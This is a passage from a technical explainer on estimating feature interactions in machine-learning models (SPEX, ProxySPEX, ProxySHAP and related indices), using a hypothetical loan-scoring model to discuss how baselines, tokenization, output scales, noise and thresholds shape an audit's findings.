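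In the review examples, the three indices picked out similar pairs but assigned different values to single words. Shapley-Taylor's value for a word is the model's score for a review consisting of that word alone, minus its score for an empty review. A one-word review is a strange input for a model trained on sentences. Faith-Shap's values for pairs can mislead in the same way as the +2 for "boring" and "disappointing". In a negative review, "headache" and "instead" had a joint effect of +0.396 because both words were negative and partly redundant.

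### Choosing an index for an audit

The choice should follow from what the auditor wants to find out:

| Audit question | Suitable index | How to avoid misreading it |
|---|---|---|
| Does this exact combination add something that its parts do not? | AND interaction | Keep all orders, and remember that everything else is masked |
| Which pairs matter most across many contexts? | Shapley or Banzhaf interaction index | Use it for ranking, and do not add up the numbers |
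| How can pairs account for the whole score without giving single variables credit for joint effects? | Shapley-Taylor | Do not treat a pair's number as its effect without other variables |
| Which short list best predicts the scores of masked inputs? | Faith-Shap if the full score must match exactly, Faith-Banzhaf if all versions count equally | Read single and pair effects together |
| What happens if a few phrases are removed from this file? | Weighted Faith-Banzhaf with *p* close to 1 | Check the important cases by masking them |

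*n*-Shapley values can help an auditor decide what order of interactions to include in an explanation. Bordt and von Luxburg note that the values change as the maximum order *n* increases only if the model contains higher-order interactions. If adding triples leaves the values for single features and pairs unchanged, the auditor has some reason to stop at pairs. For a random forest that they trained to predict income, the values kept changing up to very high orders, so an explanation limited to pairs would have hidden much of the model's behaviour.

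The axioms do not settle this choice, even if everyone agrees on linearity, symmetry, dummy and best fit. Tsai and colleagues prove that these four conditions leave two free numbers in the weights, as long as no masked version has to match exactly. Weighted Faith-Banzhaf satisfies all four for any *p* between 0 and 1. In the three-way AND, it gives each pair *p*, each single variable −*p*² and the constant *p*³. The pair's number can therefore be anything between 0 and 1, depending on how heavily the auditor masks the file. With *p* near 0, the list describes files with almost everything missing, and all its numbers are close to 0. With *p* near 1, it describes nearly complete files and correctly predicts that removing any one phrase from the full file brings the score down to about 0. An applicant asking why the lender refused the loan probably has the nearly complete files in mind, but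 no axiom in the table requires an index to describe them.

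## Can interactions be found in inputs of hundreds of words?

No auditor can run a model on every masked version of a long input. Checking only small sets of words doesn't help much, because 1,000 words form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Algorithms for long inputs therefore run the model on thousands of masked versions and assume that only a few interactions are large, though identifying those few is difficult.

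### Estimating every set up to a chosen order

The older approach fixes a maximum order and estimates the index of every set up to that order from a sample of masked versions of the input. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) collects seven such algorithms in one software library. SHAP-IQ, for example, takes a signed, weighted average of the sampled scores, while KernelSHAP-IQ fits a regression.

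Neither SHAP-IQ nor ordinary regression works well on long inputs. Thies and colleagues show that when SHAP-IQ estimates Shapley interactions of order *k* (two or more) among *n* variables from *m* masked versions, the variance can grow like *n*^(*k* − 1)/*m*. With *m* fixed, going from 20 variables to 1,000 raises this by a factor of 50 for pairs and 2,500 for triples. Regression is more accurate, but ordinary regression needs at least as many masked versions as it has terms, or about half a million for the pairs in a 1,000-word text. The shapiq library includes exact answers for testing such algorithms, but only for up to 16 variables, where 65,536 runs cover every masked version.

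Including some interactions can still help an auditor who only wants Shapley values. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the usual regression, which improves the estimates of the single-variable scores.

### Testing words in groups

The sparse Möbius transform, which Kang and colleagues published in 2024, finds AND interactions by testing groups of words. Robert Dorfman proposed group testing in 1943 as a way to find the few soldiers with syphilis using fewer blood tests. If doctors pooled the samples, one negative result would clear a whole group. Similarly, masking a group of words removes every AND interaction that includes any of them, so if a strong interaction vanishes, the group contains at least one of its words. Ten well-chosen groups are enough to identify a single word among 1,000, because ten yes-or-no answers distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

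For *K* interactions of at most *t* variables each, the number of runs grows roughly as *K* × *t* × log *n* instead of 2^*n*. In simulations with 1,000 variables and 100 nonzero interactions, the algorithm recovered all of them exactly. In real models, weak interactions are small but not zero, and they act as noise. AND interactions amplify this noise, and the same research group later reported that the algorithm fails in practice for this reason.

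### How SPEX works

SPEX (Kang et al., 2025) also uses group tests but searches for Fourier terms. Each set *T* has a Fourier term *F*(*T*). The score of a masked version is the sum of all these terms, except that *F*(*T*) is subtracted when an odd number of *T*'s members are present. Each term is the average of the scores of all masked versions, with some signs reversed, so independent errors in the scores mostly cancel.

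Suppose a long loan file gets a refusal score of 3 if both the postcode and the surname are present, and 0 otherwise. However many other words the file has, only four Fourier terms are nonzero: 3/4 for the empty set, −3/4 for the postcode, −3/4 for the surname and 3/4 for the pair. SPEX would find them as follows:

1. **Choose the masks.** SPEX connects every word at random to some of eight switches. A word is present when an odd number of its switches are on. The eight switches have 2⁸ = 256 settings, which give 256 masked versions.
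2. **Sort the terms into bins.** A Fourier transform of the 256 scores gives 256 numbers, or bins, each the sum of many Fourier terms. A set's bin depends on which switches connect to an odd number of its members. If the postcode connects to switches 1 and 3 and the surname to 2 and 3, then the pair goes into the bin for switches 1 and 2. When few terms are large, most bins contain at most one of them.
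3. **Identify the set behind each large number.** SPEX repeats all 256 runs with a chosen group of words flipped, so that present words become masked and masked words present. A term changes sign if the group contains an odd number of its members. If the group contains the postcode but not the surname, the pair's 3/4 becomes −3/4. Each repetition therefore answers one yes-or-no question about the set.
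4. **Separate terms that share a bin.** SPEX uses three different random wirings, so two terms that collide in one will probably be apart in another. Once it has identified a term, it subtracts that term from the corresponding bins in the other wirings, which may leave another term alone there.
5. **Convert the terms to an interaction index.** The AND interaction of a set *S* is (−2)^|*S*| times the sum of *F*(*T*) over every *T* that contains *S*. For the pair, this gives 4 × 3/4 = 3. For the postcode, it gives −2 × (−3/4 + 3/4) = 0.

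The groups in step 3 come from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. SPEX treats the unknown set as a message and the yes-or-no answers as a noisy transmission of it. In the experiments, the basic decoder could identify a set if its size plus the number of wrong answers was no more than five, so it could tolerate two wrong answers for a three-word set. A more elaborate decoder also tries reversing the least certain answers.

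An input of about 1,000 to 2,000 words needs 55 such groups, plus one round without flipping. That takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model runs, or about 43 million words for a 1,000-word document. An input of 12 to 36 words takes 21,504 runs, so for 14 words or fewer an auditor would do better to run all the masked versions.

Step 5 brings back some of the noise that the Fourier terms avoided. An error of 0.01 in a five-word term changes the AND interaction of those five words by 0.32, which is 2^5 times as much. The Banzhaf interaction index for order *k* has the same factor of 2^*k*, but it depends on only one Fourier term, so errors in other terms do not affect it.

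### SPEX against single-word scores

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT classified the sentiment of 160 film reviews, with each word as a variable. In the other two, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions about a text. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic, and the variables were words. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and the variables were sentences. For both, the output score measured how likely the model was to repeat its original answer when part of the text was masked.

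Kang and colleagues masked words by replacing them with a marker for unknown text, so they could also apply SPEX to GPT-4o mini using its reported token probabilities.

The table gives faithfulness as R², the share of variation in the model's output that an explanation predicts when parts of the input are masked at random. The first-order column shows the higher score of two methods, LIME (which fits a weighted linear model) and Banzhaf values.

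| Task | Variables | Model runs per input | SPEX | Best first-order | Terms SPEX kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 16–31 words | 21,504 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 209 |
| Reviews | 64–127 words | 27,648–31,488 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 118 |
| Reviews | 256–511 words | 35,328–39,168 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 100 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 31,488–35,328 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 59 |
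| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 39,168–43,008 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 36 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 16,128–21,504 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 108 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 73 |

Kang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 20% on large inputs. In relative terms, this matches the result for the longest reviews, where 0.71 is 20% higher than 0.59. The absolute gain for inputs of 64 or more variables ranged from 0.04 to 0.24. So interactions help at this length, but a large part of the models' behaviour remains unexplained, up to about half on DROP.

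SHAP did far worse than the other first-order methods, with an R² of −17.3 on the longest reviews. A negative R² means that always predicting the average score would be more accurate. The comparison is a little unfair to SHAP, because Shapley values only have to add up to the score of the complete input.

On shorter inputs, methods that enumerate every small set sometimes beat SPEX. For HotpotQA questions with 16 to 31 sentences, third-order Faith-Banzhaf scored 0.72 and SPEX scored 0.67.

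HotpotQA also has human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. The ten strongest interactions from SPEX overlapped with these labels more than those from third-order Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf, at every number of masked versions tested. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction from SPEX was exactly the three labelled sentences. Agreement with human labels is encouraging, but if a model answers for the wrong reasons, an accurate explanation should disagree with them.

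The altered trolley problem allowed a more direct check on a second model, Llama 3.2 3B, which answered it correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX assigned negative effects to many words in the last sentence, a harmless remark about the strain of pulling the lever, and found a three-way interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Deleting the whole sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, so the sentence clearly lowered accuracy, but the test does not show that those three words were responsible.

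### What the Fourier results add on sparsity

The SPEX experiments come from a different group than most of the evidence for sparse interactions, and they use much longer inputs. For reviews of over 1,000 words, SPEX predicted 71% of the variation with an average of 82 Fourier terms. Most influential terms involved fewer than five variables. A Fourier term for *t* variables contributes to the AND interactions of at most 2^*t* sets, so a short list of small Fourier terms also gives a fairly short list of AND interactions.

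The number of terms in the table fell from 209 to 82 as reviews got longer, but faithfulness fell too, so the drop doesn't show that longer reviews have fewer interactions. SPEX may have missed more of them. Its three wirings also have only 768 bins in total, which limits how many terms it can find. A few terms explain much of the output, but the results don't show whether the rest comes from a few undiscovered terms or from thousands of weak ones.

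### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy of interactions

Running a large model tens of thousands of times per decision takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs by using another regularity. When a Fourier term for several variables is large, the terms for subsets of those variables tend to be large too.

Researchers ran SPEX on 20 examples each from film reviews and image captions until its R² exceeded 0.9. For each set among the strongest terms, they removed one member at a time and scored the set by the fraction of the resulting smaller sets that were also among the strongest. For example, if the four strongest terms are the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three each score 1. The set {1, 3} scores ½, because {1} is on the list and {3} is not, so the average is 7/8. The average was above 80% in both tasks.

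Part of this result follows from the measure. A single word scores 1 whenever the empty set is on the list, so a list dominated by single words will look hierarchical. The result also comes from two small models, DistilBERT and CLIP, neither of which generates text.

Fourier terms can form a hierarchy even when some words have no AND interaction of their own, because any AND interaction produces Fourier terms of equal size for all its subsets. In the long loan file, the postcode and surname each have a Fourier term of −3/4, but their individual AND interactions are zero. The finding of hierarchy is therefore compatible with idioms such as "green hand".

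ProxySPEX uses the hierarchy as follows:

1. It runs the model on random masks, keeping each word with probability ½.
2. It fits gradient-boosted trees to the scores. These are decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The trees serve as a cheap proxy for the model.
3. It reads the Fourier terms from the trees and keeps the strongest. About 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set.
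4. If this improves the fit on held-out masks, it re-estimates the remaining terms by regression.

Step 3 needs no further runs of the model. For example, a tree might split first on whether the postcode is present and, if it is, on whether the surname is. It returns 3 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree. At each split, half the sum of the two branches goes to the existing terms, and half their difference goes to those terms with the split variable added. The surname split, between 0 and 3, gives a constant of 3/2 and a surname term of −3/2. The postcode split combines these with a branch that is always 0, which gives the same four terms as before: a constant of 3/4, −3/4 for the surname, −3/4 for the postcode and 3/4 for the two together.

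Trees suit hierarchical functions because the fitting procedure chooses one split at a time. Under random masking, the postcode raises the average score even before the tree splits on the surname, so the procedure can split on the postcode first.

Butler and colleagues used reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA texts of 64 to 128 sentences, and image–caption pairs with 60 to 85 patches and words. The question-answering model was a Llama model with either 3 or 8 billion parameters (the main text and appendix differ). For an input of *n* parts, they ran the model between 2*n* log₂ *n* and 8*n* log₂ *n* times, which is about 4,900 to 19,700 runs for a 300-word review. They used LASSO as the first-order baseline.

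ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average, and it kept improving with more runs after LASSO had stopped. With the same small numbers of runs, SPEX matched LASSO only towards the upper end of the range.

On the reviews and the image captions, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. It was only about three times faster for reviews and five times faster for captions, because fitting the trees also takes time. The speedup should be larger for models that are slower to run.

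### Successors from 2026

ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. Thies and colleagues' ProxySHAP is meant to correct this difference. The indices it covers are linear, so the model's interaction equals the trees' interaction plus the interaction of the residual, the part of the score that the trees get wrong. ProxySHAP computes the trees' interaction exactly and estimates the residual's by sampling. It also computes interactions from deep trees much faster, because its running time does not grow exponentially with their depth.

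Its error was lower than that of ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ across the benchmark, and it ran with more than 1,000 variables. However, the residual correction inherits the variance of the sampling estimators. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 variables, or when the number of masked versions is far above *n*^(*k* − 1), which is a million for triples among 1,000 words. When they explained CLIP with 60 to 72 variables, the correction made the computation about ten times slower without improving the explanation. For long documents, an auditor therefore still relies mostly on the trees.

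Many of the tabular models in the benchmark are boosted trees, which favours a tree-based proxy. But ProxySHAP kept its advantage on language, image and graph models, so this bias doesn't explain the whole result.

Searching for interactions is not always worthwhile. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), a first-order method matched ProxySPEX on attention heads using fewer runs, though ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its usual budget. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* lists SPEX, ProxySPEX, and restricting the analysis to a few important variables as practical options for studying interactions in long texts.

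### When the assumptions are false

SPEX works only when a model has few large Fourier terms, and even a very simple model can have many. Suppose each of 1,000 words adds the same small amount to the score. The model then has 1,000 equally strong single-word terms, so about four share each of the 256 bins in every wiring, and SPEX can identify very few of them. A linear regression would recover them all from the same data. It makes sense for an auditor to fit the linear regression too, and to trust SPEX only where it predicts better.

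ProxySPEX has trouble when a function has large terms for some sets of variables but not for their subsets. Butler and colleagues simulated a function made of ten Fourier terms, each for a random set of five variables, with no lower-order terms. ProxySPEX's boosted trees predicted it poorly because no single split reduced the error. Parity has the same structure, but SPEX handles it easily if it involves few enough variables. If SPEX and ProxySPEX disagree, one possible reason is that the function has this structure.

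Both kinds of failure usually produce a low R² on masks that the algorithm did not use. An auditor should therefore ask for this R² for each file, since an average of 0.71 over many reviews can include some that the method explains badly.

### What R² on random masks leaves out

A high R² is limited evidence that the explanation fits the file the lender judged, because randomly masked versions rarely resemble that file. If each of 1,000 words has an even chance of being masked, nearly every masked version keeps between 450 and 550 of them. The score therefore measures how well the explanation predicts the model's response to texts with about half their words missing.

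Suppose a refusal score increases by 1 if a missed payment is present and by 3 if ten other phrases are all present. The lender refuses at a score of 2 or more. The complete file scores 4, mostly because of the ten phrases. But random masking leaves all ten in place in only one of 1,024 versions of the file, so they add little to the variation in scores. An explanation that includes only the missed payment has an R² of about 0.97, but it predicts a score of about 1 for the complete file, which would mean approval.

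The auditor can catch this error by comparing the explanation with the model on the complete file and on versions with only a few phrases removed. If each phrase stays with probability 0.9, all ten phrases appear together in about 35% of masked versions. ProxySPEX could fit its trees to such masks, but SPEX would need a new design because its switches turn each word on in half of the masked versions.

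### Reading the list

An explanation with 82 terms is a lot to read for one decision, even though it is a tiny fraction of the 2^1,000 possible terms. An auditor who sampled 100 long files would have about 8,200 terms to read. The Fourier terms are also hard to interpret directly because their signs alternate. Converting them to AND interactions makes each entry easier to understand but can lengthen the list, because one five-word term contributes to 31 non-empty sets.

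Kang et al. and Butler et al. both acknowledge that people find interactions slow to interpret, and both call for better visualization. Using sentences as variables, as in HotpotQA, gives a shorter and more meaningful list of interactions but hides those within a sentence. When the variables are single words, an interaction may link the 212th word to the 847th, and the auditor has to go back to the document to see whether the connection makes sense.

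The few strongest interactions are the most useful for deciding what to test next. An auditor can replace the words in the top three or four combinations in a loan file with synonyms, as Butler and colleagues did with the trolley problem, and run the model a few more times for each combination. The code for SPEX and ProxySPEX is now part of the shapiq library, so an auditor no longer has to write the decoding algorithm to run the search.

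## How much does the explanation depend on the auditor's choices?

Two auditors can analyze the same loan file with the same method and get different lists of interactions without either making a mistake. Each has to decide what replaces a masked word, what counts as one input variable, which output score to explain, how strong an interaction must be to make the list, and which files to examine. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reviews single-feature methods and concludes that none is free of such assumptions. It cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues in which six methods explained the same predictions, and the median rank correlation between the explanations was below 0.5.

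### The baseline value

An interaction compares the input with its baseline, so a different baseline gives a different comparison. Suppose a model outputs (x − 2) × (y − 3), and the auditor wants to explain an input with x = 3 and y = 4, where the output is 1. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, use this example to compare two choices of baseline:

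| AND interaction | Baselines x = 2, y = 3 | Baselines x = 1, y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none (constant) | 0 | 2 |
| x | 0 | −4 |
| y | 0 | −3 |
| x and y | 1 | 6 |

Both lists add up to 1, and each matches the model exactly on its own masked inputs. But the Shapley value of x is 0.5 with the baselines on the left and −1 with those on the right.

Ren and colleagues call 2 and 3 the correct baselines because they produce the simplest list. They prove that, for a product like this one, *m* incorrect baselines can turn one pattern into as many as 2^*m*. Since most of the extra patterns have low order, their method learns baselines by making low-order effects as weak as possible. On artificial functions with known correct baselines, it recovered them for 87% to 99% of the variables.

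For images, they masked random patches and measured how much interaction strength remained, as a share of the strength in the original image. They first subtracted the strength found in white noise. Lower numbers are better:

| Baseline | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values predicted from the visible patches | 0.38 | 0.40 |
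| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The zero baseline, which Li and Zhang used for handwritten digits, did worst on the digits, and the average baseline did worst on the photographs. A baseline that works for one dataset can therefore be a bad choice for another. The learned baselines did best on both, but that is partly because the method searches for baselines that weaken interactions. The comparison used only 20 images per dataset.

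Learned baselines are a poor choice for testing sparsity, because an auditor who picks baselines to shorten the list can't treat its shortness as a discovery about the network. The baseline that gives the shortest list may also not be the relevant comparison. If a typical applicant has x = 1 and y = 1, the longer list describes how this applicant differs from a typical one.

Measuring faithfulness doesn't settle the choice of baseline either. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural networks that model physical systems, found that zero and mean baselines gave about equally faithful explanations but very different attributions for the same sample. Each explanation is scored on how well it predicts the model's output on inputs masked with its own baseline, so both can do well. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) reports that masking with zeros or noise worsened one performance measure by only 4%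 to 5% on a time-series dataset. For the same reason, this small change is weak evidence that the explanations agreed.

The choice of baseline can change which method scores best on a benchmark. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, the optimal attribution method is different with a baseline of zeros than with one of random noise. A test in which interactions beat single-feature scores is therefore more convincing if it gives the same result with a second baseline.

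### Masked inputs are unlike the training data

Language models learn mostly from complete text, so their training teaches them little about what a blanked-out word means. Qin and colleagues blank out a word by replacing it with the model's token for unknown words or, if there isn't a suitable one, its padding token. In many of the Qwen models they tested, the padding token also marks the end of a text. They argue that the replacement removes a word's meaning without adding anything unnatural.

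*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that models that generate text one token at a time have never learned to treat padding tokens or embeddings of zeros as missing information. The paper's own model was trained with a mask token. The objection is convincing, especially for an end-of-text marker, which could lead the model to treat the words after it as part of a different document.

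A single odd response to a masked input can affect the whole list. The score of the fully masked input enters the formula for every AND interaction, with a plus sign for even orders and a minus sign for odd ones. Suppose the loan model gives a blank file a score of 0.5 instead of 0, while its other seven scores stay the same. The list then changes as follows:

| Set | Blank file scores 0 | Blank file scores 0.5 |
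|---|---|---|
| missed payment | 1 | 0.5 |
| postcode | 0 | −0.5 |
| surname | 0 | −0.5 |
| missed payment, postcode | 0 | 0.5 |
| missed payment, surname | 0 | 0.5 |
| postcode, surname | 3 | 3.5 |
| all three | −1 | −1.5 |

The postcode alone now appears to count in the applicant's favour, although the model scores every file with any content exactly as before. Allowing OR interactions helps here because a single one of −0.5 for all three phrases accounts for the odd score. It would help much less if the model gave odd scores to many different masked versions.

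Another option is to fill the gaps with real values. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between drawing them from all cases and drawing them only from cases that match the visible part. Unmatched values can produce implausible files, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. Matched values look more realistic but bring in correlations from the data. If a lender's model uses only the surname, and surnames vary by postcode, then unmasking the postcode changes which surnames replace a hidden one. The explanation then gives the postcode an effect even though the model ignores it.

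*GRANITE* (2026) treats the masking method and the handling of interactions as separate dimensions of an explanation. To find out why two explanations disagree, an auditor can therefore compute both with the same masking method and check whether they still disagree.

### How the input is divided

When an auditor merges two variables, the effects that involve either or both of them add up. If the postcode and surname become a single "personal details" variable, their interaction of 3 becomes an order-one effect of 3. The order of an interaction therefore depends on both the model and how the auditor divides the input into variables.

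Tokenization makes this harder to control. Qin and colleagues use whole words because models split them differently. For example, Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into two tokens, while Qwen3-8B treats it as one. Tokenizers also tend to keep common words whole and split rare ones. Suppose a lender's model penalizes certain surnames in one postcode, and the auditor treats the postcode and each surname token as separate variables. The penalty could be an order-two interaction for a common one-token surname and an order-four interaction for a rare three-token one. An auditor who looked only at pairs could find the bias against the common surname and miss the same bias against the rare one.

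Chen and colleagues left out stop words, which have little meaning of their own. An auditor who does the same should check the list of excluded words, since standard lists often include "not".

### The output score

Suppose a file has two warning signs, each adding 2 to the log-odds of refusal. With both masked, the log-odds are −4. The lender refuses when the probability of refusal is 50% or more. The auditor could explain the log-odds, the probability, or the decision itself (1 for a refusal, 0 for an approval).

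| Warning signs present | Log-odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Either one alone | −2 | 0.119 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 | 1 |
| **AND interaction** | **0** | **0.28** | **1** |

The interaction in probability is 0.500 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018, or about 0.28. The model adds the two signs on the log-odds scale, but its decision follows an AND rule. If the log-odds started at 0 instead of −4, the interaction in probability would be about −0.28, and the two signs would look redundant. So "the model combines the two signs with AND logic" is an incomplete description unless the auditor names the scale.

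Which scale to use depends on the question. An applicant who wants to know why the lender refused the loan cares about the decision, and neither sign was enough alone to cause the refusal. An auditor who wants to know whether the model treats the combination as more than the sum of its parts should look at the log-odds. If the lender uses the probability to set an interest rate, the interaction of 0.28 matters too.

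Even one research group uses different scores for different tasks. Chen and colleagues use log-odds for text, but for images they use the network's raw score for the digit 3. A patch that only lowers the other digits' raw scores raises the log-odds of a 3 but leaves its raw score unchanged.

The explanation also depends on which answer the auditor chooses to explain. Qin and colleagues explain the score for the correct answer, while Chen and colleagues, in their experiments on SQuAD, explain the word to which the model assigns the highest probability. These are the same when the model is right, but an auditor investigating an error would get different lists of interactions from the two choices.

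### Noise

Each variable added to an interaction doubles the variance of independent noise, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each score grows to 0.057 for an interaction of five variables and 0.32 for one of ten.

Noise alone can produce a long list of salient interactions. Suppose a file has ten variables and its strongest interaction is 3, so the usual threshold of 5% of the strongest interaction is 0.15. Even if every other interaction were zero, noise of 0.01 would push about 58 AND interactions over the threshold on average, mostly of orders six to eight. For comparison, Ren and colleagues found an average of 29 to 51 salient interactions in three language models after correcting for noise.

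Some of the noise comes from how an auditor gets the scores. An auditor who estimates a probability of 50% by asking the model repeatedly needs 40,000 answers to get the standard error of the log-odds down to 0.01, or about 41 million for the 1,024 masked versions of one file. Direct access avoids this sampling error but not rounding errors. Qin and colleagues ran their models in 16-bit arithmetic, in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 1/64 apart. Rounding can shift a number in that range by up to 0.008, and rerunning the model in the same way would usually reproduce the error.

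Correcting the scores for noise risks deleting weak interactions. Chen and colleagues limit the correction to each score to 2% of the difference between the full and fully masked scores, so a difference of 3 allows a correction of up to 0.06. The extraction can then delete any single AND interaction weaker than 0.06 by correcting the score of every masked version in which it is active.

Such effects can be real. A surname that adds 0.05 to the log-odds of refusal raises the odds by about 5%, which would matter a great deal if it happened in every file. The correction could remove this effect from each file's list, so the auditor should keep the uncorrected scores. Averaging the surname's uncorrected effect over many files would reveal a consistent bias, because random errors tend to cancel out.

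Repeated analyses of the same model can also disagree, as Chen and colleagues' extractions from BERT did. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) finds that sampled Shapley values can look stable across runs when researchers compare the sizes of the scores, even though the top-ranked features change. An auditor should therefore check whether the top few entries stay the same, since those are the ones people will read.

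### The salience threshold

Researchers use different thresholds to decide which interactions to keep. Ren and colleagues keep those above 5% of the strongest interaction's strength, and Qin and colleagues use 10%. Cheng and colleagues use 2% of the average difference between the model's scores on the full and fully masked inputs. If interaction strength declines exponentially with rank, raising the threshold from 5% to 10% of the strongest removes about a quarter of the retained interactions.

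A threshold tied to the strongest interaction can also hide an effect that has not changed. Suppose a surname and a postcode have an interaction of 0.5 in a file whose strongest interaction is 3. The threshold is 0.15, so the explanation includes the pair. If the file also contains a bankruptcy with an effect of 12, the threshold rises to 0.6 and the explanation omits the pair. An auditor looking for discrimination should set a fixed threshold, based on how large an effect would be unacceptable.

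Comparisons between models seem to depend less on the threshold. Qin and colleagues ranked 50 language models by how much their interactions changed when the prompt changed, at each of 16 thresholds from 5% to 20%. The average rank correlation between the rankings was 0.99. The lists for individual inputs may have been less stable.

### The wording and the sample of cases

The explanation also depends on the text around the input variables. Qin and colleagues put multiple-choice questions into five templates that differed only in details such as "Answers:" or "ANSWERS::". When a change of template changed a model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed their sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept the same sign and roughly the same strength. Most salient interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

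The instability measure is 0 for an interaction that doesn't change and 2 for one that reverses its sign. Model averages ranged from 1.27 to 1.75. If every interaction kept its sign, an average of 1.27 would mean that strengths typically changed by a factor of about 4.5. Instability was lower for larger models, instruction-tuned models and prompts with worked examples, mainly because their low-order interactions were more stable.

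Some of this instability may come from the extraction, since two extractions from the same scores can also differ. High-order interactions changed most, as expected from noise. But models with less stable interactions also gave less consistent answers, so the measure probably captures some real differences between models. Either way, a list of interactions from one prompt is weak evidence about how the model handles the same question when it is worded differently.

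Small samples can miss a pattern. If an interaction is salient in 5% of a lender's files, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of missing it. The auditor needs 59 files for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Samples of about 20 inputs are common in this literature, which may be enough to show that interactions tend to be sparse but not to show that a particular bad combination is absent.

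The results may not carry over to a new version of the model either, so a lender that retrains its model needs a new audit. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that retraining can change explanations even when accuracy stays about the same, especially on small datasets.

### What to publish with the list

According to Sarpong and Commey, dependence on a baseline is a fault only if researchers don't state which one they used or present their result as the only possible one. They propose a ten-item reporting checklist for single-feature explanations. An auditor who publishes a list of interactions should report at least the following:

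1. **Baseline:** what replaced the masked variables, and which of the main interactions keep their sign with a different baseline.
2. **Input variables:** how the auditor chose and grouped them, which words stayed fixed, and what happens when the important phrases are split or merged.
3. **Output score:** the answer and scale, with the model's four scores for every pair that supports a conclusion, so that readers can calculate the interaction on another scale.
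4. **Threshold:** its numerical value, and how many interactions pass at half and at twice that value.
5. **Noise:** the largest correction allowed, and the list with and without corrections.
6. **Repeatability:** how much the top ten interactions overlap when the auditor repeats the extraction or rewords the prompt.
7. **Faithfulness:** the prediction error on the complete file, on versions with one or two variables masked, and on heavily masked versions.
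8. **Cases:** how many files the auditor examined, how they were selected, and in how many of them each main interaction appears with the same sign.
9. **Realistic replacements:** what the model does when the auditor replaces the words in the main interactions with plausible alternatives and leaves the rest of the file intact.

Checking most of these choices takes little compute when inputs are short. An auditor who saved the full probabilities can reuse the same model runs to test a new threshold or output score, while a second baseline for ten variables takes another 1,024 runs. The auditor should fix the main settings before seeing any results. Otherwise, a lender auditing its own model could try several baselines and scales and publish the combination under which postcode and surname no longer interact.

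## Do interactions reveal shortcuts that single-feature scores miss?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not a good reason for it. A hospital's tag on an X-ray, for example, may predict a disease only because that hospital treats the sickest patients. How much interactions help an auditor find a shortcut depends on what the model has latched onto:

| Shortcut | Example | Single-feature scores | Interactions |
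|---|---|---|---|
| One telling feature | A hospital tag | Can point to it | Show it as an order-one effect |
| A combination | A surname that counts only in one postcode | Can point to the parts, but not to the rule | Show the joint effect |
| A property that is not an input variable | Overall colour, length or writing style | Spread it over many variables | Also spread it over many variables |

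### One telling feature

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) measured how reliably first-order methods find planted words. They inserted artificial words into film reviews and online comments, made those words determine the label, and mixed the altered texts into the training data. Models trained on this mix classified nearly all new altered texts correctly, while models trained only on the original texts got 50% right. The models trained on the mix therefore relied on the inserted words.

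Some of the shortcuts were single words. Others were a word that counted only when a second word was also present, or a pair of words whose order determined the label. Precision is the share of planted words among the top-ranked ones, counting the top one for single words and the top two for the others. These are averages over three datasets:

| Model and method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
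|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient size | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| LSTM, gradient size | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

Gradient size, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's embedding, worked almost perfectly on BERT but poorly on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. Multiplying the gradient by the input had the opposite problem. For single-word shortcuts, an auditor would gain more from choosing the right first-order method than from adding interactions.

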